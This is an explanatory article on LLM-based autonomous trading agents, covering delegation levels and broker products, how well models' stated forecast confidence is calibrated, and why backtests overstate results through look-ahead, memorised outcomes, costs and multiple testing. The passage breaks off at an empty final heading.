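# Autonomous trading agents: when they should act on their own forecasts, and how to limit and check them

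## What a trading agent does, and which decisions can be handed to it

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades in financial markets without a person entering each one. Automated trading is much older than today's AI, and much of it follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance. The newer agents usually run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read news, take instructions in plain English and operate other software. Some of these agents follow rules that a person wrote, while others forecast prices themselves and trade real money on those forecasts.

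*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, distinguishes trading agents from prediction models by what they produce. A prediction model produces a number, such as a stock's expected return next month, and somebody else decides what to do about it. An agent repeatedly takes in market information, reasons about it, places orders and uses the results in the next round. Only 80 of the studies evaluated a system by the results of the tradable actions it produced, whether in a simulation, on past data or in a live market. Most of the others deal with components such as forecasting models, or describe a system without testing it.

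The loop has several steps, so an owner can hand over some and keep others. For example, an owner might let an agent collect data but not let it decide how much to buy.

### One trade, step by step

Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an account for an agent, and the agent considers the stock ROAR, which trades at $50 a share. The agent first looks up the current price, recent news about the company, and what the account already holds.

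Then the agent makes a forecast, a prediction of a price, return or event with a stated or implied probability. Suppose it gives ROAR a 60% chance of reaching $55 within a month and a 40% chance of falling to $46. The expected price is 0.6 × $55 + 0.4 × $46 = $51.40. If the probabilities are right, each share is worth $1.40 more than its $50 price, and that difference, before trading costs, is the edge. The edge shrinks if the agent has overestimated the chance of a rise. If the true chance is about 44%, the trade only breaks even, and at 40% the agent overpays by 40 cents a share.

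Even with a positive edge on ROAR, the agent still has to choose it over everything else the account could hold, including cash, and then decide on the size of the position. A position is the amount of an asset that an account holds; a long position gains when the price rises, a short one when it falls. Forty shares of ROAR make a long position of $2,000, a fifth of the account. If the price drops 8%, to $46, the account loses $160, or 1.6%. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money that backs it, and it multiplies this loss. If the owner puts up $2,000 and borrows another $2,000 to hold a $4,000 position, the same 8% fall costs $320, or 16% of the owner's stake.

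The agent now sends an order, an instruction to the broker to buy or sell. A market order accepts the best available price, while a limit order sets the worst price the buyer will accept. Finally, the agent exits the position. It might sell at $55, at $46 to stop the loss, or when the month ends. The time limit is easy to overlook, but an agent that holds on past it has a position that its forecast no longer covers.

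The broker's software handles only some of these steps. *Trading with your agent*, from the US broker Robinhood, lists the functions available to agents in the product's early, stocks-only form. An agent could fetch prices for up to 20 stocks at once, look up positions, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel the order. The list has no function for forecasting or for choosing the stock or the size. The language model does that, and the broker receives an order like any other.

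Owners judge a run of trades with a few standard tests and measures. A backtest applies a strategy to past market data, and paper trading applies it to live prices with simulated money, so neither puts real money at risk. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point, so an account that climbs to $10,400 and then sinks to $9,360 has had a drawdown of 10%. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of that return. An account that earns 12% a year when safe government debt pays 4%, with volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what exposure to the market and to known investment styles would have earned. If the same account moved one for one with a market that returned 10%, and had no tilt towards any known style, then 10 percentage points of its return came from market exposure,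 which takes no skill, and its alpha was the remaining 2.

### A rule and a forecast on the same stock

A trading agent can follow a rules-based strategy, in which trades follow from conditions written down beforehand, or it can trade on its own forecast. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes sample instructions for a stock with the ticker ROAR. Under one, the agent buys $100 of ROAR whenever the price falls 2% or more in a day, which is a rules-based strategy. Under another, it reads news, social sentiment and recent quotes and builds a case for and against the stock. If the owner lets the agent act on its conclusion, it is trading on its own forecast.

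If ROAR falls 3% after news that it has lost a large customer, the rule buys $100 of stock, whatever the reason for the fall. The forecasting agent might conclude that the market has overreacted and buy $2,000, or that the price will fall further and sell what the account holds. The agent can use information that the rule ignores, but it can also misread that information or respond differently to the same news on another day.

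The rule contains a forecast too. Buying after a fall makes sense only if falls tend to reverse, or if the owner wants to hold more of the stock anyway and likes a lower price. The owner made that judgement once, and the agent doesn't revisit it. Robinhood's sample instruction also has no condition for selling and no limit on total spending, so twenty bad days would put $2,000 into a falling stock even if the agent followed the instruction exactly. The rule is easy to check, since anyone can use the price record to see whether the agent should have bought on a given day. Checking forecasts takes a long series of them, because a trade based on a sound forecast of a 60% chance that ROAR will rise can still lose money.

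An agent that carries out a rule its owner wrote falls in between. Public, another US broker, built its product around this case. According to Public's *Agents* help pages, the owner describes a strategy in plain English and approves a written plan, which the agent then runs the same way every time. Public acknowledges that the conversation that produces the plan is not deterministic. The AI therefore uses its judgement to turn the owner's words into a plan, which the owner can inspect before any money moves. In its prompting guide, Public (2026) gives "Buy the dip on tech stocks" as an example of an instruction too vague to run. The system asks which stocks to buy, how large a fall counts as a dip, how much money to commit and from which account.

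That translation matters because a prompt can be ambiguous. In another of the guide's prompts, the owner asks the agent to help generate $2,000 in "protective put premiums" if the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, rises above 25. A put is an option that gains value when a price falls. Investors who want protection buy puts and pay the premium, while those who want to generate premiums sell puts and lose money in a crash. The prompt could therefore mean buying protection or selling it to someone else. If the owner approves a plan based on the wrong reading, the plan will repeat that mistake every time it runs.

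Even a clear plan needs rules for situations its owner did not think about. If a condition comes true while the market is closed, Public queues the action for the next session, when the price may be rather different, unless the plan restricts it to regular hours. If trading in a stock has halted, the agent skips the run and notifies the owner. If two agents have plans for the same stock, each follows its own plan, even if one is buying what the other sells.

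The same ROAR rule is applied less reliably when an owner types it to a general-purpose agent connected to a brokerage account. Unless the agent first turns the rule into code, the model has to interpret the instruction correctly for every purchase.

### Four levels of delegation

How much an agent may do alone is its delegation level. For the ROAR purchase the four levels look like this:

| Level | What happens |
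|---|---|
| Advise | The agent reports that ROAR looks cheap. The owner decides, and enters any order by hand. |
| Propose for approval | The agent prepares an order for 40 shares. Nothing reaches the market until the owner confirms it. |
| Act within hard limits | The agent buys on its own, but software outside the model rejects any order above $2,000. |
| Act without outside limits | The agent buys whatever the account can pay for. Only its instructions restrain it. |

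The last two levels can look the same to the owner. A rule such as "never put more than $2,000 into one stock" in the agent's instructions is a request, which the model may misread or lose track of. If the broker's software enforces the same rule, it is a hard limit that the agent cannot override, whatever it concludes about ROAR.

Each step of a trade can have its own level of autonomy. An owner could let the agent read any public source, treat its forecasts as advice, allow it to choose freely from a list of twenty stocks, and have code cap each purchase at $500. The owner might also give the agent more freedom to sell than to buy. Holding a purchase overnight for approval usually means a missed opportunity, while holding a sale meant to stop a loss can let the loss grow by the minute. But an automatic sale can happen at the bottom of a brief plunge, so it needs limits too.

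Approving the order is also a weaker check on the forecast than it appears. The owner sees a stock, a quantity and a price, which may all look reasonable even when the 60% forecast behind them is wrong. A cap on size limits the damage whether or not anyone spots the error.

### What brokers and exchanges allow now

Ordinary investors already face these choices. Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026 as a trial version for stocks only. Customers connect their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents take actions in outside applications. Robinhood's examples at launch included buying oversold stocks by a tested rule and shifting a portfolio towards "the strongest opportunities" in AI or semiconductors. The second example requires a new forecast each time.

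The agent trades from a separate account and can spend only what the customer deposits there. This hard limit protects the customer's other money, but does not by itself stop the agent from putting the whole deposit into one stock. A connected agent can also read the positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The customer gets a phone notification after each trade. Previews show an order before it goes out, but a customer who has told the agent not to ask will not get the chance to refuse.

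The customer can also press a button to disconnect the agent. Robinhood says this pauses trading, but doesn't say whether it cancels orders already waiting in the market, as a full kill switch would. Existing positions stay open, and the customer has to decide what to do with them. Robinhood's risk disclosure warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and its terms make the customer responsible for losses.

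The product has since expanded, and by mid-November 2026 Finder, a comparison site, listed long stock positions, options and crypto among the things agents could trade. Agents still could not trade futures or event contracts, or place options orders that combine several contracts. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) also announced Robinhood Agents, which are built into its app and need no technical setup. They ask the customer to approve each trade by default, but the customer can switch approval off, which moves them from the second delegation level to the third. Finder found that not every customer had approvals for outside agents yet, because Robinhood was still rolling them out. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* page still listed Loops, standing instructions under which an agent would trade on a schedule or around the clock, as "coming soon".

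Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, a count that includes price lookups. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported these as transactions. Finder gives about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trades, or roughly $8,000 of trading per account. Many people are experimenting with fairly modest sums, but the figures don't show whether they made money.

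Public (2026) began rolling out its agents on 31 March, two months before Robinhood. Its launch text, reprinted in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, promised "no independent decision-making". With discretion this narrow, Public allows its agents a wider set of actions than Robinhood does in some respects. They can trade stocks and crypto, place options orders that combine several contracts, and move cash between a customer's accounts. Owners can pause or delete an agent instantly, but as of June they could not backtest a plan inside the product, which is odd because fixed rules are the easiest strategies to backtest.

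The crypto exchanges tend to give agents broad access. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026), which covered Coinbase's launch on 11 June, highlighted isolated subaccounts and spending limits. Coinbase itself said that the isolated portfolio was optional, that customers could use their main account instead, and that a maximum trade size would come "soon". Gemini (2026) announced a similar MCP connection in April. The Paypers' *Gemini launches agentic trading platform via MCP* reports that the connection gives an agent every action that Gemini's programming interface offers. The evidence on Binance is weaker because it comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*. The summary describes a platform with no built-in loss limits, where the only risk controls are the limits that users set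 on their own subaccounts, which puts an agent at the fourth level if its user sets none.

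## Whether an agent's stated confidence can be trusted

The case for buying ROAR depended on the agent's forecast of a 60% chance of a rise. If the true chance was about 44%, the trade had no expected profit. Language models produce probabilities like this for almost any question, so an owner needs to know how often such forecasts come true.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. It is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than its record supports.

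### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents each forecast whether ten stocks will rise this month. Both predict that all ten will rise, and seven do, so each agent is right seven times out of ten. But agent A gave each stock a 70% chance of rising, while agent B gave each a 95% chance.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

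- Agent A: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- Agent B: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725

Agent B picked as many winners, but it scores worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Almost all of its penalty comes from the three misses.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, though. A third agent might give 100% to five of the stocks that rose and 40% to the other five, two of which rose. It would be exactly as well calibrated as agent A, but it would score 0.12 because it could distinguish the stocks that were more likely to rise. Researchers therefore often report calibration separately. They group forecasts with similar probabilities, measure the gap between probability and frequency in each group, and average the gaps. The result, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B.

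### Why a good score may not make money

A market price is a forecast, most clearly in a prediction market. A contract there pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of roughly 80%. An agent that copied every price as its forecast would match the market's Brier score, which is usually quite good, but it would never find a trade worth making. To make money, it needs forecasts that differ from the price and are more accurate.

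The agent's forecast also has to be closer to the true probability than the market price is, by more than the cost of trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives the fee for an order that executes immediately on Kalshi, a US prediction market, as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. If the true chance is 51%, an agent that knows this exactly and buys at 50 cents still loses an average of 0.75 cents per contract.

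An agent can be calibrated across all its forecasts and still be overconfident on the ones it trades, because it buys where its forecast is furthest above the price, and those forecasts are the most likely to be too high. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed a small archive of Polymarket trades in which the agent had estimated that it had an edge every time. On the contracts that had resolved, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 (lower is better), well above the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

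### What the tests found

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 models on Prophet Arena, a test that uses live prediction-market questions. The comparison covers 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and market prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Its calibration error was lower, at 0.042 against the market's 0.069. Yet betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts returned an average of only 94.3 cents per bet.

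Part of that loss comes from the betting rule, which required a bet on every market even when the forecast and the price nearly agreed. Betting on the market's own probabilities returned 89.9 cents per dollar, so GPT-5's forecasts may have added a few cents. Some models beat the market on forecasts made well in advance, but prices reflected late news sooner than the models' forecasts did.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models using prices, available orders and news from Polymarket, recorded between 6 and 12 February 2026. The models could skip markets, and they stated a confidence for each trade they chose. The simulation discarded trades with confidence below 60%, filled the rest at the prices available at the time, and staked more on those with higher confidence.

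| Model | Average confidence | Correct | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.5% | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 85.9% | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 86.2% | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.6% | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.8% | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Trinity-Large | 87.1% | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.8% | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Average confidence barely varied between models, so it did not help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Trinity-Large had the highest confidence, 87%, but was wrong more often than right. Those results are inconsistent if confidence meant a probability, though the prompt left some room to read it as conviction about the trade. A model that is wrong that often can still profit if the contracts it buys are cheap enough, which is why MiMo earned more than the more accurate Gemini. I would not read much into those two profits,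 since they came from a single week and included a few long shots that returned more than 1,000%.

Another test found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, while their accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%. When they were more than 90% confident, they were still wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest gap, with 73.8% confidence and 69.3% accuracy. Better models don't explain the difference from PolyBench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 took both tests and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 9 points in Nel's and about 30 in PolyBench. The two tests also used different questions and prompts.

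Nel also reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this figure is probably far higher than the true error. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and only one of GPT-5.2's forecasts was below 50%, although its accuracy shows that it must often have answered "no". It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Trading software that treated this confidence as the probability of "yes" would turn a confident "no" into an order to buy "yes".

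The best forecasting systems have improved considerably since then. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics. In the institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. AI systems reached parity sooner, by July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also statistically level with the superforecasters.

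These are specialised systems. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines several models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

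A trader has to beat the market price, which is a different test from matching superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices, using results up to 11 August 2026. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price by about 0.02 Brier points, which would be significant if they were the only two entries tested. Dominus considers it fair to test them that way because other people had singled them out beforehand, but Cassi had attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard.

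Much of the models' accuracy came from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without a ten-day-old market price in the prompt. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting that old price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

### Where overconfidence comes from

One possible cause of overconfidence is that a model that writes out its reasoning before answering builds a case for one outcome and then gives a probability to match. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning sharply reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high. Nel draws a similar conclusion, but partly from the doubtful GPT-5.2 figure. The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because in spring 2026 it ran some models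 with the same prompt at different reasoning settings. On a score that penalises overconfidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 points with extra reasoning and 6.2 without, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and 6.5. The margins of error overlap, but these results give no sign that extra reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Nel suggests that if raters prefer decisive answers, this training could also push the models' stated confidence up. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the hedge fund Bridgewater, blames the same kind of training for the opposite problem. Its models hedged towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserved 85%.

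How the question was asked may explain some of the disagreement. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence, and Cheng and colleagues asked for trades. Alur and colleagues and Yang and colleagues asked for a probability, and found hedging or fairly small calibration errors. If so, a model told to find a good trade will tend to be more overconfident than the same model asked how likely an event is. This is a guess, because the tests also differ in their models and questions, but an owner could easily check it by asking for the probability before mentioning a trade.

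Markets can also behave differently from anything in the training data. In PolyBench, the models' confidence stayed between 80% and 90% in every category, including crypto, where they lost heavily. Unfamiliar conditions could explain this mismatch, but short-term crypto prices are hard to predict in any conditions. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 got only 4 of 11 crypto questions right, but its Brier score on them was 0.240, close to that of a constant 50% forecast, so it seems to have been suitably unsure. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration when conditions change as an unsolved problem. PolyBench covered one week of forecasts and Nel's questions spanned 46 days, so we can infer little from either about how the models would do in a crash.

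### What the repairs gain

The easiest fix is to run the forecast several times and average the results. Two runs of the same model can differ considerably because they find different articles or start from different base rates. Alur and colleagues found a plain average hard to beat. Having another model read all the forecasts and choose a final number did worse, because it gave outliers too much weight. Having that model look up facts that would settle the disagreements helped more.

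Combining different bots also helps, up to a point. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the top bot trailed a team of professional forecasters by 4.5 points per question, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer the ten best bots combined trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points, but all 274 combined trailed by 12.08. Weak forecasters make the combined forecast worse, and averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares. If every run relies on the same misleading article, their agreement makes the forecast look safer without making it more accurate.

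Recalibration corrects errors that consistently run in one direction. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplies by a number *a*, adds a number *b*, and converts the result back. The owner fits *a* and *b* to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Agent B's 95% has log-odds of 2.94. With *a* = 0.29 and *b* = 0, the log-odds fall to 0.85, which converts back to 70%, and B's Brier score improves from 0.2725 to 0.21. In practice, ten forecasts would be far too few to fit *a* and *b*.

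A multiplier above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which helps when a model's forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report large gains from this kind of correction, but when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed multiplier of √3 to a different set of forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A correction that improves one agent's forecasts can worsen another's, and a new version of the underlying model may need a new correction. Different kinds of question may also need separate corrections, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries one for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources.

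Recalibration also adds no new information about the stock. If the agent's 60% forecasts have come true only half the time, correcting for that shrinks the edge on ROAR from $1.40 to 50 cents a share, and the owner learns mainly that the trade is worse than it looked.

An owner can pull the forecast further toward the market price by blending the two. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. The system alone was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. ROAR's price is not a probability, but an owner can blend it with the agent's expected value in the same way. If the agent's $51.40 gets a quarter of the weight and the $50 price gets the rest, the result is $50.35, and the remaining edge of 35 cents may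 not cover trading costs. Blending gains little if the agent has already copied the price, and it can do harm in a thinly traded market where the price is a poor forecast.

The last fix is to ask the agent for a stake instead of a probability. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and let them bet up to 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction. Bets of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for bets of 1,000 or less. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison group gave only yes-or-no predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that a stake is more informative than a stated probability. All bets also paid even odds, whereas a market charges more for likely outcomes.

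Results with real market prices are mixed. In PolyBench, scaling bets by confidence improved the return of all seven models, though five still lost money. Wang and colleagues instead scaled bets by the stated edge, and the loss grew from 10.7% of the money staked to 55.5% on the same 58 trades. A model can be rightly confident about a favourite whose price already reflects its chances. A large stated edge means the model disagrees strongly with the market, and in this small sample the market was usually closer to the truth.

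## Why backtests make trading strategies look better than they are

The 58 Polymarket trades are too few to judge an agent, and gathering more at live prices takes months. A backtest can run a strategy through years of past prices in an afternoon, but a backtested profit is weaker evidence than the same profit earned live. The researcher who designs the backtest knows how those years turned out, and a language model may have learned this in training. The researcher or the model can also keep trying strategies until one makes a profit on the past prices.

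### Information from the future

A backtest has look-ahead when it uses information that was not available at the time of the trade. Suppose ROAR closes at $50 on Tuesday, the company reports strong earnings at 6 p.m., and the stock opens at $54 on Wednesday. If the backtest matches news to prices by calendar date, the agent reads Tuesday's report, buys at Tuesday's close and makes 8%, a trade nobody could have made because the report came out after the close. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark that separates alpha from market exposure, avoids this by replaying each headline at the minute it was published.

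The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future into a backtest. Someone who tests an agent on Tesla and Amazon today is choosing companies that became famous partly because their shares rose, and leaving out companies that went bankrupt. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. The designers of the agent FinCon limited it to stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a stock's eligibility depended partly on its news coverage during the test period.

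Careful programming can remove these leaks, but a language model's memory is harder to deal with. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's share price went up or down on 29 July 2020. The prompt gave only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". Kodak had just announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% that day. If a backtest uses this model to predict what happens after the loan headline, it may only be testing the model's memory.

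Gao and colleagues asked the same question about many companies and dates, and measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". Recall was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training data, which end in December 2023, and fell almost to zero right after. The model's forecasts from headlines also predicted the next day's returns better where recall was high. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third, but this effect disappeared after December 2023.

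In a backtest, an agent that remembers past outcomes can do better than one that analyzes the available information. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, had agents trade before 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw only the ticker and the dates, it correctly predicted whether the stock would beat the market for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Over the whole sample it was right 57.9% of the time, while no agent that read the headlines, competitors' results and insider filings did better than 54.5%.

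An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash made simulated profits by using outcomes it had memorized. On announcements before its cutoff, it earned an average of 0.33% per trade when it was given the company's name and 0.01% when it was not. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per trade with the name. The name made almost no difference for the other three models that Wang compared in this way, so models don't always use the outcomes they have memorized.

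In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agents on GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023. They used two periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, when the market rose by nearly the same amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. The model's memory of the earlier period is a likely cause, but Xu and colleagues warn that a fall in performance cannot establish this alone, because two periods with the same market return can differ in other ways. A second test in *Profit Mirage* provides more direct evidence. When the researchers altered the news, prices and company data that the agents saw, the agents still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time.

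An owner can't count on the agent's written reasoning to show that it used knowledge of later events. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compares economic forecasts that models made when given the real date with those they made when given a false one. For May 2021, every model predicted higher GDP growth when given the real date, yet the explanations hardly ever mentioned later events.

### Trades that cost nothing

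A trade costs money even at a broker that charges no commission. Suppose buyers of ROAR pay $50.02 and sellers receive $49.98. An agent that buys and later sells loses the 4-cent spread on each share, which hardly matters if it holds for a month and has an edge of $1.40 a share.

But suppose another agent buys every morning and sells every afternoon, and gains an average of 3 cents a share before costs. Over 250 trading days, a backtest that ignores costs shows a profit of $7.50 a share, or 15%. After paying the spread, the agent loses a cent a share each day, or 5% over the year.

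Large orders cost more per share because they move the price against the trader. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) uses a common approximation in which this extra cost per share grows with the square root of the order's size, so it doubles when the order is four times as large. Short sellers also pay to borrow the stock. If the agent uses a language model, fees of $1 per trading day take 2.5% a year from a $10,000 account.

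In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye, Han and colleagues reproduced TradingAgents, a published system, on five stocks over one year. Xu and colleagues report that its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them, and that a reader can't reconstruct all the costs from the published results.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

A short backtest gives a poor estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio. If the strategy's yearly returns have volatility σ, the average return over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its standard error is roughly 1/√*T*. With one year of data that is about 1, so a strategy with no edge has about a one-in-six chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.

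Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which would be respectable for a stock strategy, takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years to reach that threshold. A strategy with a ratio of 1 takes four years, and one with a ratio of 0.3 takes 44. These are the times at which the *expected* t-statistic reaches 2, so after 16 years, about half of all strategies with a true ratio of 0.5 would still be below 2.

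Making more independent trades helps show sooner that a strategy works, because it raises the Sharpe ratio if each trade has an edge. Recording the same trades more often helps little. As Gencay points out, a high-frequency firm that makes thousands of trades a day can therefore show within months that its strategy works. An agent that makes a few large bets each month needs longer.

Gencay's own tests show that a profit can be weak evidence that a strategy works. A trend-following strategy across 39 funds returned 55% from 2017 to 2025, but its Sharpe ratio of 0.49 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same nine years.

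Agents that learn from their own trades have the same difficulty. Some keep a memory of lessons and give a lesson credit when a decision that used it turns out well. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) found that this credit correlated above 0.9 with the result of holding every asset in equal amounts, and almost not at all with what the lesson had contributed. Such an agent will tend to trust the lessons it used when the market rose, whether or not they helped.

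### The best of many trials

Suppose an agent tries 100 strategies on one year of data, and none of them has any edge. Their measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best one will have a measured ratio of about 2.5, which would be very good for a real fund.

The table gives the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of several worthless strategies, if their results are independent:

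| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 4 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Human researchers have always had this problem, and Xia and colleagues note that finance had statistical corrections for it before language models existed. An agent makes it worse because it can run a hundred backtests before its owner sees any results. Picking the top performer from a leaderboard of a hundred agents creates the same problem.

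The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for the number of trials. It starts by working out how good the best result would look if every strategy were worthless:

SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

*N* is the number of trials and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. With 100 trials and a variance of 1, SR₀ is 2.53.

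The next step is to measure how far the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, lies above that threshold:

Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × SR + (*k* − 1)/4 × SR²)]

In this formula, *T* is the number of returns, such as 252 for a year of daily data, and both Sharpe ratios are per return, not per year. *s* is skewness, which measures how lopsided the returns are, and *k* is kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. They matter because a strategy that earns a little most days and occasionally loses a lot can have a good Sharpe ratio until its first large loss.

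The deflated Sharpe ratio is a confidence level between 0 and 1, despite its name, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Suppose the best of 100 one-year backtests has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 and its returns follow a bell curve. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.68, so it fails. If the owner had chosen this strategy in advance and tested no others, the threshold its Sharpe ratio had to beat would be zero, and its deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.99.

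Gencay applied this to an agent built on GPT-4.1, using a system that recorded every strategy the agent tested. Over 102 trials on data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for an equal-weighted portfolio of all the stocks. The threshold had risen to 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, so the strategy narrowly failed. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and earned 4.7% in total, while the equal-weighted portfolio earned 40.8%.

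Trials are hard to count because the number depends on how the researcher picks the result and how similar the versions are. Xu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries four prompts with three memory settings, for 12 versions of an agent, and runs each five times. Picking the version with the best average is a choice among 12, while reporting the best single run is a choice among 60. Similar prompts also tend to produce similar trades, so the 12 versions may amount to only three or four independent trials.

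### What 91 papers reported

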